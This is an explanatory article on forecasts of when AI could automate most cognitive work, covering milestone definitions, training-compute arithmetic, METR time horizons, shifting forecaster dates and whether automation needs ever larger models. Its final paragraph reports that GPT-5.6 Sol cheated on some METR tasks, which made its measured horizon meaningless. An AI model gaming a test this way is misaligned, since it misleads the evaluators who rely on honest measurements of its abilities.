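# When AI could automate most cognitive work, and whether it will take ever larger models or a spread of medium-large ones

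## What is being forecast, and what counts as a large model?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write software, draft documents, analyse data and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Forecasters try to estimate when such systems will be able to do most cognitive work, meaning paid work that a person can in principle do entirely through a computer. This includes bookkeeping, programming, translation and much legal work, but not nursing or plumbing. Published estimates range from the next few years to the middle of the century and beyond.

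People also disagree about how large the models that automate cognitive work will need to be. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts guided, that advances over the past decade came largely from using more computation to train each new model. Some people think automation will require this trend to continue, with a few companies training models far larger than any today. Others expect many developers to train models that are much smaller than the largest but good enough for most jobs. Views about size tend to shape views about timing, because anyone who thinks automation needs much larger models also has to ask how soon a company could build them.

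### Four milestones

Forecasters often use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean different events. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, tries to avoid the term for that reason. The definition matters most to people who expect powerful AI within a few years. Cotra argues in the newsletter that, for them, a different definition can easily double or triple the wait. At least four events need separate names.

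**Automating coding.** The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more measurable definition. An AI is an Automated Coder if, with 5% of the company's computing power and no human coders, it could keep work going as fast as human coders would without any AI. Human engineers may still be worth having at that point.

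Cotra defines three levels of automation that can apply to any field. A field reaches "adequacy" when machines can make any progress in it without people, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when losing the machines would set the field back more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner only hinders a computer. Farming is heavily mechanized but has not reached even adequacy, because the tractors would stop without people. Automated Coder roughly corresponds to parity in coding.

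**Automating AI research.** AI research involves writing code, but also choosing what to investigate, picking the experiments and drawing the right lessons from them, a skill that the AI Futures Project calls research taste. Its Superhuman AI Researcher milestone requires an AI with full command of coding and the taste of the best human researcher, which would make the company's human researchers obsolete. Cotra uses a looser test, which is met if the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. Cotra admits that the figure is arbitrary and places it somewhat beyond parity. Forecasters care about this milestone because AI that does AI research could bring forward all later milestones.

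**Being able to do most cognitive work.** FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) defines AGI as the point at which AI could do most purely cognitive labour at better quality, speed and cost than people. AI that did this work better and faster than people but at a higher cost would not count. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, uses the definition to compare forecasters and acknowledges that it fits some of them only loosely. The AI Futures Project sets a higher bar, Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In its model, such a system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. OpenAI's definition of AGI covers most economically valuable work and does not exclude physical jobs.

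**Replacing that work across the economy.** An AI system may be able to do a job for years before an employer hands it over. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, therefore distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it spreads into products and workflows, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. Transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, belongs at this end of the range because it is defined by its effect rather than its abilities.

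The gap between ability and replacement is hard to estimate. Sarma and colleagues point out that American factories saw sector-wide productivity gains from electricity only two to four decades after they began to adopt it. But software spreads faster than electrical wiring, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A 2023 survey of AI researchers is a poor guide to how long adoption takes. Its median answers were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues take the later date to include economic deployment. That reading is doubtful because the question, as the AI Futures Project quotes it, was about "all human occupations becoming fully automatable", which still concerns what machines could do. Much of the 69-year difference may come from the wording.

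### How developers make models and measure them

An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict large amounts of data, mostly text cut into short pieces called tokens. Each wrong prediction leads to small changes in the parameters. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs and is rewarded for completing them correctly. A training run is the continuous computation that produces a model, excluding earlier experiments and later use.

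The unit for the size of a run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A simple rule gives a good estimate of the total. To process a token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so a pass through the model takes about two FLOP per parameter, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI.) In training, a second pass runs backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as much computation as the first. Two and four make six:

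training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × 10¹⁴ = 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, usually written as 6e26.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues also describe estimating training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. If a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed, a run of 6e26 FLOP would take a little under six months.

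The rule counts only active parameters, the ones a model uses for a given token. Many recent models divide their parameters into groups, known as experts, and use only a few groups for each token, so their total is much larger than their active count. Epoch AI counts only the active experts when it estimates training compute, but headlines about a model's size usually give the total. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, as its name indicates, has 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active ones, so using the total in the rule would overstate its training compute almost twelvefold.

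Applying the rule to pretraining tokens alone also leaves out the computation used in reinforcement learning, both to generate the model's attempts and to train it on them. In some recent models, this computation is no longer negligible.

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. Generating a token takes only the forward pass, about two FLOP per active parameter, so the model in the example above could produce some 300 trillion tokens with the computation used to train it. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, write out long intermediate steps before they answer and so use far more inference compute per question. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, and from extra inference compute, though larger pretraining runs still help.

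Methods also improve, so raw FLOP is a poor way to compare runs from different years. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gain from better methods. If new methods let a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the computation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁷ by the older standard. Researchers can't observe this multiplier directly, so they infer it from how well models perform. Effective compute can keep rising even while the largest run stays the same size. In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, more than half of the progress towards AGI comes from software.

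Epoch AI compares models' abilities by combining their scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 on its release in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. The highest score rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared and has risen by about 14 a year since. The index measures ability, not size. A small Qwen model with 3 billion active parameters scored 145 in April 2026, well above the original GPT-4.

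Two other measures recur in the forecasts. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or an organisation's work, so an engineer with an uplift of 2 does the same work in half the time.

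### Growth and spread

One view about model size is that AI will be able to do most cognitive work only if developers keep doing very large training runs, each using at least ten times the compute of the largest run two years earlier. The other view is that medium-large models from many developers will be able to do most cognitive work whether or not the largest run keeps growing. A medium-large model is one trained with between a hundredth and a third of the compute of the largest run at the time.

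Both cut-offs are our choices, and others would be reasonable. Tenfold growth in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year, is fairly modest. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated growth of 4.6-fold a year, or about 21-fold in two years, so growth could slow a lot and still meet this cut-off. If the largest run used 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, medium-large models would lie between 6 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This range moves up as the largest run grows, unlike fixed legal thresholds such as the European Union's 10²⁵ FLOP, which Kumar and Manning (2025) expect between 103 and 306 models to exceed by the end of 2028.

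The claim that the largest training run keeps growing is separate from the claim that many developers train medium-large models some way behind it. Both describe what developers do, and either can be true without the other, which gives four combinations. People tend to present the two views as rivals, as if the industry had to choose between one giant model and many middling ones.

| | Many developers train medium-large models | Few developers do |
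|---|---|---|
| **The largest run keeps growing** | A few companies lead with ever larger models, and a crowd follows with a fraction of their compute. Customers can choose between the strongest model and many cheaper ones. | The leaders pull away. Almost everyone else rents access to their models or makes do with much smaller ones. |
| **The largest run stops growing** | The leaders run into a limit on money, power, chips or usefulness, and others gather behind them. Progress comes mainly from better methods, reinforcement learning and inference compute. | Investment dries up across the field. A few companies go on training models of about the same size, with little competition from below. |

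Epoch AI built its projection in much this way. It treated investment in the largest run and the number of models with more than a tenth of that run's compute as separate inputs. In its cautious scenario for 2030, the largest computing cluster costs $30 billion and only three models a year come that close to the top. In its aggressive one the cluster costs $1 trillion and 56 models do. Those scenarios pair fast growth with wide spread and slow growth with narrow spread, but nothing in the arithmetic requires the pairing. (Epoch AI's count covers everything above a tenth, the largest run included, so it is not a count of medium-large models.)

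In practice, growth and spread can help or hinder each other. An investment boom can fund both. A bigger model at the top can also help followers through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. But chips are scarce, so a company that buys more of them for one enormous training run leaves fewer for everyone else.

None of the four combinations shows whether automation needs the largest model. Companies might keep building bigger models for uses such as scientific research long after medium-large ones could do most office work.

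The difference matters for who holds the strongest systems and who can oversee them. The essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* points out that a few companies could develop all the leading models while many firms run them as services and billions of users decide what they do. One reader objected that whoever owns the models and the hardware can cut the others off. The author replied that such companies depend on their customers' money and may have contracts to honour. The objection seems stronger if one or two developers are far ahead, because their customers would have nowhere else to go and the developers might keep their best models for themselves. A government would, however, know whom to inspect. If many developers have models nearly as strong, customers can switch, but inspectors have to follow dozens of organisations in several countries. Some of those organisations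 will release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware and which no one can recall once released.

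## When do forecasters expect AI to be able to do most cognitive work?

Most forecasts published in 2026 put the arrival of AI that can do most cognitive work between 2027 and the late 2030s. The AI Futures Project has the earliest detailed dates. Its members think AI will probably outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027, and they see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. As recently as August, one of them expected AI to overtake human researchers around 2030.

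### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 in which a fictional company automates coding and then AI research over the course of 2027. Some readers took the title for a firm prediction, and the group later added a note explaining that 2027 was its single most likely year for AGI and that its members' medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but not decades before it. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than Automated Coder. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the project's coding forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

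In December 2025 the group released a new model with later dates. The median for Automated Coder was then late 2029 for Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and early 2032 for Lifland. The next month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that press coverage of the change contained substantial errors. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) gave 2029 to 2032 as the group's new dates for AGI, but these look like the December medians for Automated Coder, which is a different milestone.

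By April 2026, the dates were moving earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project brought Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Its dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved about a year and a half earlier. New models had kept to the fast trend in time horizons, and both forecasters now thought horizons were doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced the length of tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete 80% of the time from three years to one.

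In August Lifland and colleagues published new dates for Automated Coder, this time including Brendan Halstead's:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three use the same model and much the same evidence, but their 90% dates differ by up to forty years. They agree much more about how early the milestone could come than about how late.

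Much of the difference comes from how far each of them trusts the model. Kokotajlo stayed close to its result because he was struck that three ways of estimating the date gave similar answers. Halstead thought its 70% chance by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. He suspected that AI systems' judgement and trustworthiness might improve more slowly than their technical skill, which would limit their usefulness. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unnoticed mistakes in the model. He was glad he had done the same in 2025, when an earlier model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he said 2030. He also thought a shortage of training data might slow progress more than the model allowed for.

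For its August forecasts and later ones, the AI Futures Project decided to assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. The group had previously been unclear on this point, though some of its members were already making that assumption. Anyone who thinks a slowdown is likely should expect later dates than the group gives, even if they agree with the rest of its analysis.

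On 10 November the group moved its dates again, by much more. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August the group's model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development down. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%.

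The estimate of 35% to 65%, from the same update, is for Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work. Press reports, including one by the Latvian news site Jauns.lv (2026), described it as the chance of AI that can automate most office tasks by the end of 2027, which is a much less demanding milestone. Anyone who accepts the estimate should think this lesser milestone is at least as likely, because AI that could automate all white-collar work could also do most office tasks.

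Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved by about three years in less than three months, largely because of one report about one company. The authors wrote the update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would overturn the main conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the direction in *Quickly, There's No Time* but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone acts to slow development. He also thinks forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because the companies had been describing the same acceleration all along, which would make the group's shift in November mostly a late adjustment.

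### Other forecasters' dates

Other forecasts of automated AI research give later dates, but they also predate METR's report. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, described a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model that put 99% automation of AI research and development at around 2032. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a looser milestone, the point at which an AI company would lose less by firing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines* puts Greenblatt's probability of this by the end of 2028 at 30%, with a median of early 2031.

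Both may be out of date. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

Fewer people have published dates for AI that can do most cognitive work, and their definitions differ. Greenblatt uses the AI Futures Project's definition. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, asks when AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 and updated in October 2026, is about AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people.

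| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What AI could do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Greenblatt | 2026, before METR's report | The same | 12% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2028, median mid-2032 |
| Alexander | 2026 | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027 |
| 80,000 Hours | October 2026 | Almost all cognitive tasks, better than people | Over 50% by 2035 |
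| Surveyed AI researchers | 2023 | Every task, better than people | Median 2047 |

The survey's date of 2047 is much later than the rest, partly because "every task" includes physical ones. The survey is also old, and the results of such surveys have not been very stable. Sarma and colleagues note that the median was 13 years later in a survey conducted only a year before, and that asking about the same milestone in different ways can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The 2047 date should therefore not be read as the field's settled view in late 2026.

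Prediction markets and crowd forecasts give earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that the central estimates from these sources put AGI in the 2030s. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform, the expected wait for AGI had fallen from around 50 years to around five as of 2025, even on questions that require the AI to have some skill in robotics. Forecasts have moved earlier in nearly every source. But the forecasters read each other and react to the same new models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

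Very few of these forecasts cover when AI would replace workers across the economy, which Alexander treats as a separate question. According to one reader's summary, he gives a 50% chance to his central scenario, in which AI does half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. Even if AGI arrived in 2027, most of the change could then happen in the 2030s.

### What the heads of AI companies expect

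The people who run the largest AI companies mostly expect AGI within a few years. 80,000 Hours has collected their statements. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI ten years away in autumn 2024, three to five years away in January 2025, and "only a few years" away in June 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2026 that, if current trends continue, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years at most. By July, Sam Altman of OpenAI was talking as if the singularity, the point at which AI progress moves beyond human control or understanding, had already begun.

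In January 2026, according to Observer, Amodei said the industry was six to 12 months away from AI that handles most software engineering from start to finish, which would mean January 2027 at the latest. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, predicted in 2026 that AI would fully automate most tasks done at a computer within 12 to 18 months. Mint's *Microsoft AI Chief Mustafa Suleyman has a grim warning* also quotes Elon Musk's view that AGI might arrive in 2026, which has less than a month left.

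The heads of AI companies can see unreleased models, but they also have a reason to impress investors, and outsiders can't easily tell which matters more in a given statement. Anthropic made one of the firmer predictions, that what it calls "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt put the chance of this at about 6%, but gave the company some credit for making a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

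### The case for later dates

The best argument for later dates is that even if AI is soon superhuman at mathematics and much of coding, it could still struggle with long, ill-defined tasks. Todd sets out this argument for 80,000 Hours, though he leans towards early dates himself. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly check whether the model has succeeded. It can do this for a proof or a program that has to pass tests, but not for a business strategy that takes two years to play out. Such tasks are also poorly represented in training data, and they make up a large part of most professional jobs. Software engineers, for example, spend much of their time working out what to build and coordinating with other people. If coding takes up half their time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job still takes 55% as long as before, so their output less than doubles.

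AI might then remain a very good tool that people have to direct. Once it had taken over the easily checked work, revenue would stop growing, open-weight models would catch up, and investors would have less reason to pay for further research. Progress would slow before AI could do the work that is harder to check.

AI may also need years of experience in real workplaces to learn some jobs, and current models don't keep learning on the job as a new employee does. An economic crisis or a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could cut investment. Todd thinks most of these problems can be overcome but could delay AGI until the late 2030s. He also argues that computing power and the research workforce cannot keep growing at their present rates much beyond 2030. If he is right and AGI hasn't arrived by around then, it could take considerably longer.

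Todd's main reply to the sceptics is that AI is improving at messy tasks too. METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its collection, though from a lower starting point. This is reasonable evidence about the direction of progress, but even these tasks are tests with a defined outcome, and the sceptics are concerned with work that has none.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts with data published in 2026 on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and found that AI could handle much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. From June to October, the length of task that AI could complete at 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than either AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. Naam concludes that the gap between forecasts and reality is widening.

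Greenblatt had looked at the same gap earlier in the year, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, and reached a different conclusion. He estimated that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tests, and that the gap was not growing quickly. If horizons double every four months, a constant threefold gap delays progress on real work by only about six months. A widening gap would matter much more, because the benchmark trend would become a steadily worse guide to real work.

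Naam's data are more recent, but they cover only five months and mostly one company. He makes little use of figures from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, because the company has not published comparable data. METR measured that acceleration partly with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is built from benchmarks, so Naam's objection also applies to some of the evidence behind the November forecasts.

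Several well-known sceptics have shifted their views. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, said it would take about a decade to make AI agents work properly. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He was describing how useful the agents had become, and gave no new date for full automation. Yann LeCun, long a sharp critic of language models, now expects AGI in "several years", according to 80,000 Hours. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that AI would need to learn continually on the job before it could do most work. Mowshowitz lists him among those who reconsidered their dates after METR's report.

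### How well earlier forecasts have held up

Nobody can check forecasts of AGI yet, but the dates of many smaller AI predictions have passed. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting political events) and the general public were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd estimates that when they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to 18 months.

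| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
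| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Surveyed AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027. He did better on time horizons, forecasting six hours by the end of 2026. He considers himself on track, but that assessment seems generous, since his own article for 80,000 Hours puts the best models at about three hours in September. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also be too high.

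The misses are correlated. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters could not tell whether the new pace would last. Todd says he often split the difference between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did so would have underestimated progress on almost every measure, so the table partly counts the same mistake several times. It is good evidence that forecasters underestimated this particular acceleration, but weaker evidence that they will underestimate progress over the next few years, because many of them, including Todd, have since adjusted.

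The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, AI 2027, in a similar way. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. Kokotajlo calculates that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. The group also got some predictions wrong. It had expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened.

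A single percentage hides large differences between the measures. An essay on the blog Second Thoughts points out that the original 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. Uplift, which is much closer to automation, had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. Part of that shortfall arose because the group later lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began, but the group accepts that actual progress is also behind. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction, and Todd's figures support this. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Revenue is harder to game than a test because customers have to find the product worth paying for. But they will also pay for a tool that makes their employees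 faster, so high revenue does not show that AI can do a whole job alone.

Forecasters have been more accurate about the wider economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he judges that they were right. People who predicted both rapid progress on tests and little economic change have therefore done well. Their record doesn't show whether the economic effects are late or tests are a poor guide to what AI can do at work. Forecasts of automation itself can soon be checked. Amodei's deadline for software engineering is January 2027, and the AI Futures Project's forecast for AI research is the end of that year.

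## How are the forecast dates calculated?

Most forecasts that come with a calculation work in the same way. The forecaster picks a quantity that tracks AI progress, such as effective compute or time horizon, and estimates the level at which AI would reach the milestone. The date then depends on how fast the quantity is growing. If it grows by the same factor every year:

years to wait = log(required level ÷ current level) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

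If a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the milestone is three years away. If it needs 10,000 times today's effective compute instead, the wait is four years, so a tenfold mistake about the requirement shifts the date by only one year. A mistake about the growth rate can matter just as much. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, the thousandfold increase would take 4.3 years.

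### Compute

The oldest method compares computers with the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces it to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who based their predictions on how many operations the brain performs each second. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he revised this to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted the late 2020s.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, and how quickly better methods would raise effective compute. Its median date for AGI was 2050. The comparison with the brain is the weakest part of this method, because an artificial network might learn much less efficiently than a brain, or might not need to resemble one.

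Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model takes its requirement from the same comparison, but assumes AI speeds up its own development before it reaches that level. Davidson divided AI research and development into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to automate all of them than to automate 20%. As AI takes over more tasks, more work goes into improving methods, which raises effective compute and automates still more tasks, though each improvement takes more effort than the last. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds the wider economy, where investment pays for compute, compute automates work, and the resulting growth pays for more investment.

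Davidson's settings originally gave 2040. Computing power and methods then improved faster than he had assumed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that the same model with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

The AI Futures Model, the source of many of the earliest dates, keeps most of this structure but bases the compute requirement on AI's past progress instead of the human brain. It extends a trend in AI capabilities to the level of an Automated Coder, then projects when effective compute will be high enough to reach that level. The projection allows for slower growth in chips, investment and staff, and for faster research as AI helps with more of it. The group runs the model many times with different settings to get a range of dates.

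The trend in time horizons gives a rough estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and time horizons double three times a year, so each tenfold increase in effective compute goes with three doublings. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon nine doublings longer than today's, it needs three tenfold increases, or about 1,000 times today's effective compute.

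Effective compute is hard to estimate because it depends on how one measures ability. The AI Futures Project uses the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. In August it put the leading model at 161 points, with the top score rising by 15 points a year. The group acknowledges that treating training compute as a single number that determines ability is becoming harder to defend.

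### Time horizons

The AI Futures Project first set its requirement using METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and in January 2026 METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A computer can check the result of every task. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work as fast as they can, and uses the average time of their successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent, which is a model with tools for using a computer, then attempts each task six times.

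METR fits a curve to the results that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the length of the task, k sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than that. An AI with this horizon can't necessarily do everything an employee does in 12 hours, because the employee may already know the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer on a first day, and that someone who already knew the project would be faster.

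Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Forecasts based on the older trend soon fell too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 that was already above the long-run trend, but looked too low within weeks because of Opus 4.6.

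The original doubling time was about seven months. After adding more long tasks in January, METR (2026) estimated 197 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. That is 3.6-fold, 7-fold or 17-fold growth per year. Some of the difference from earlier estimates comes from the choice of tasks. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges two serious weaknesses in forecasting from this trend. One is that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from three years to one. The table shows how much this matters. It starts from an 80% horizon of three hours in April 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours. It uses METR's doubling times for the 50% horizon, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

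| 80% horizon required | Doubling every 197 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | May 2029 | May 2028 | September 2027 |
| One working year | April 2031 | August 2029 | July 2028 |
| Three working years | March 2032 | March 2030 | December 2028 |

Even three years may be too short. If people keep some advantage on very long projects, no finite horizon would be enough.

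The other weakness is that forecasters disagree about the shape of the trend. The AI Futures Project expects doublings to get faster, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling. With a first doubling of 131 days, AI would reach a one-year horizon in July 2028, instead of August 2029 under steady doubling, and an infinite horizon in late 2029.

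The model's forecast depends heavily on this assumption. With Eli Lifland's settings, the December 2025 version forecast an Automated Coder in late 2030. One reader who made horizons grow at a constant rate with effective compute got 2042.

The data so far give little support for either a speed-up of this kind or a slowdown. In March 2025 METR found that steady exponential growth fitted its results much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity, and it has since seen no sign of growth levelling off. Growth could still speed up or slow down in the future.

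Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another complication by re-analysing the results of 26 AI systems on METR's tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks are clearly harder. Raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024. It does not explain the growth since then, because o1's horizon was already above 30 minutes. From o1 to Opus 4.6, horizons doubled about four times in 14 months.

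That calculation relies on the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6, which is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval runs from five to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few left that could show its limit. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January collection that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

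Cheating can make a model's measured horizon almost meaningless. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

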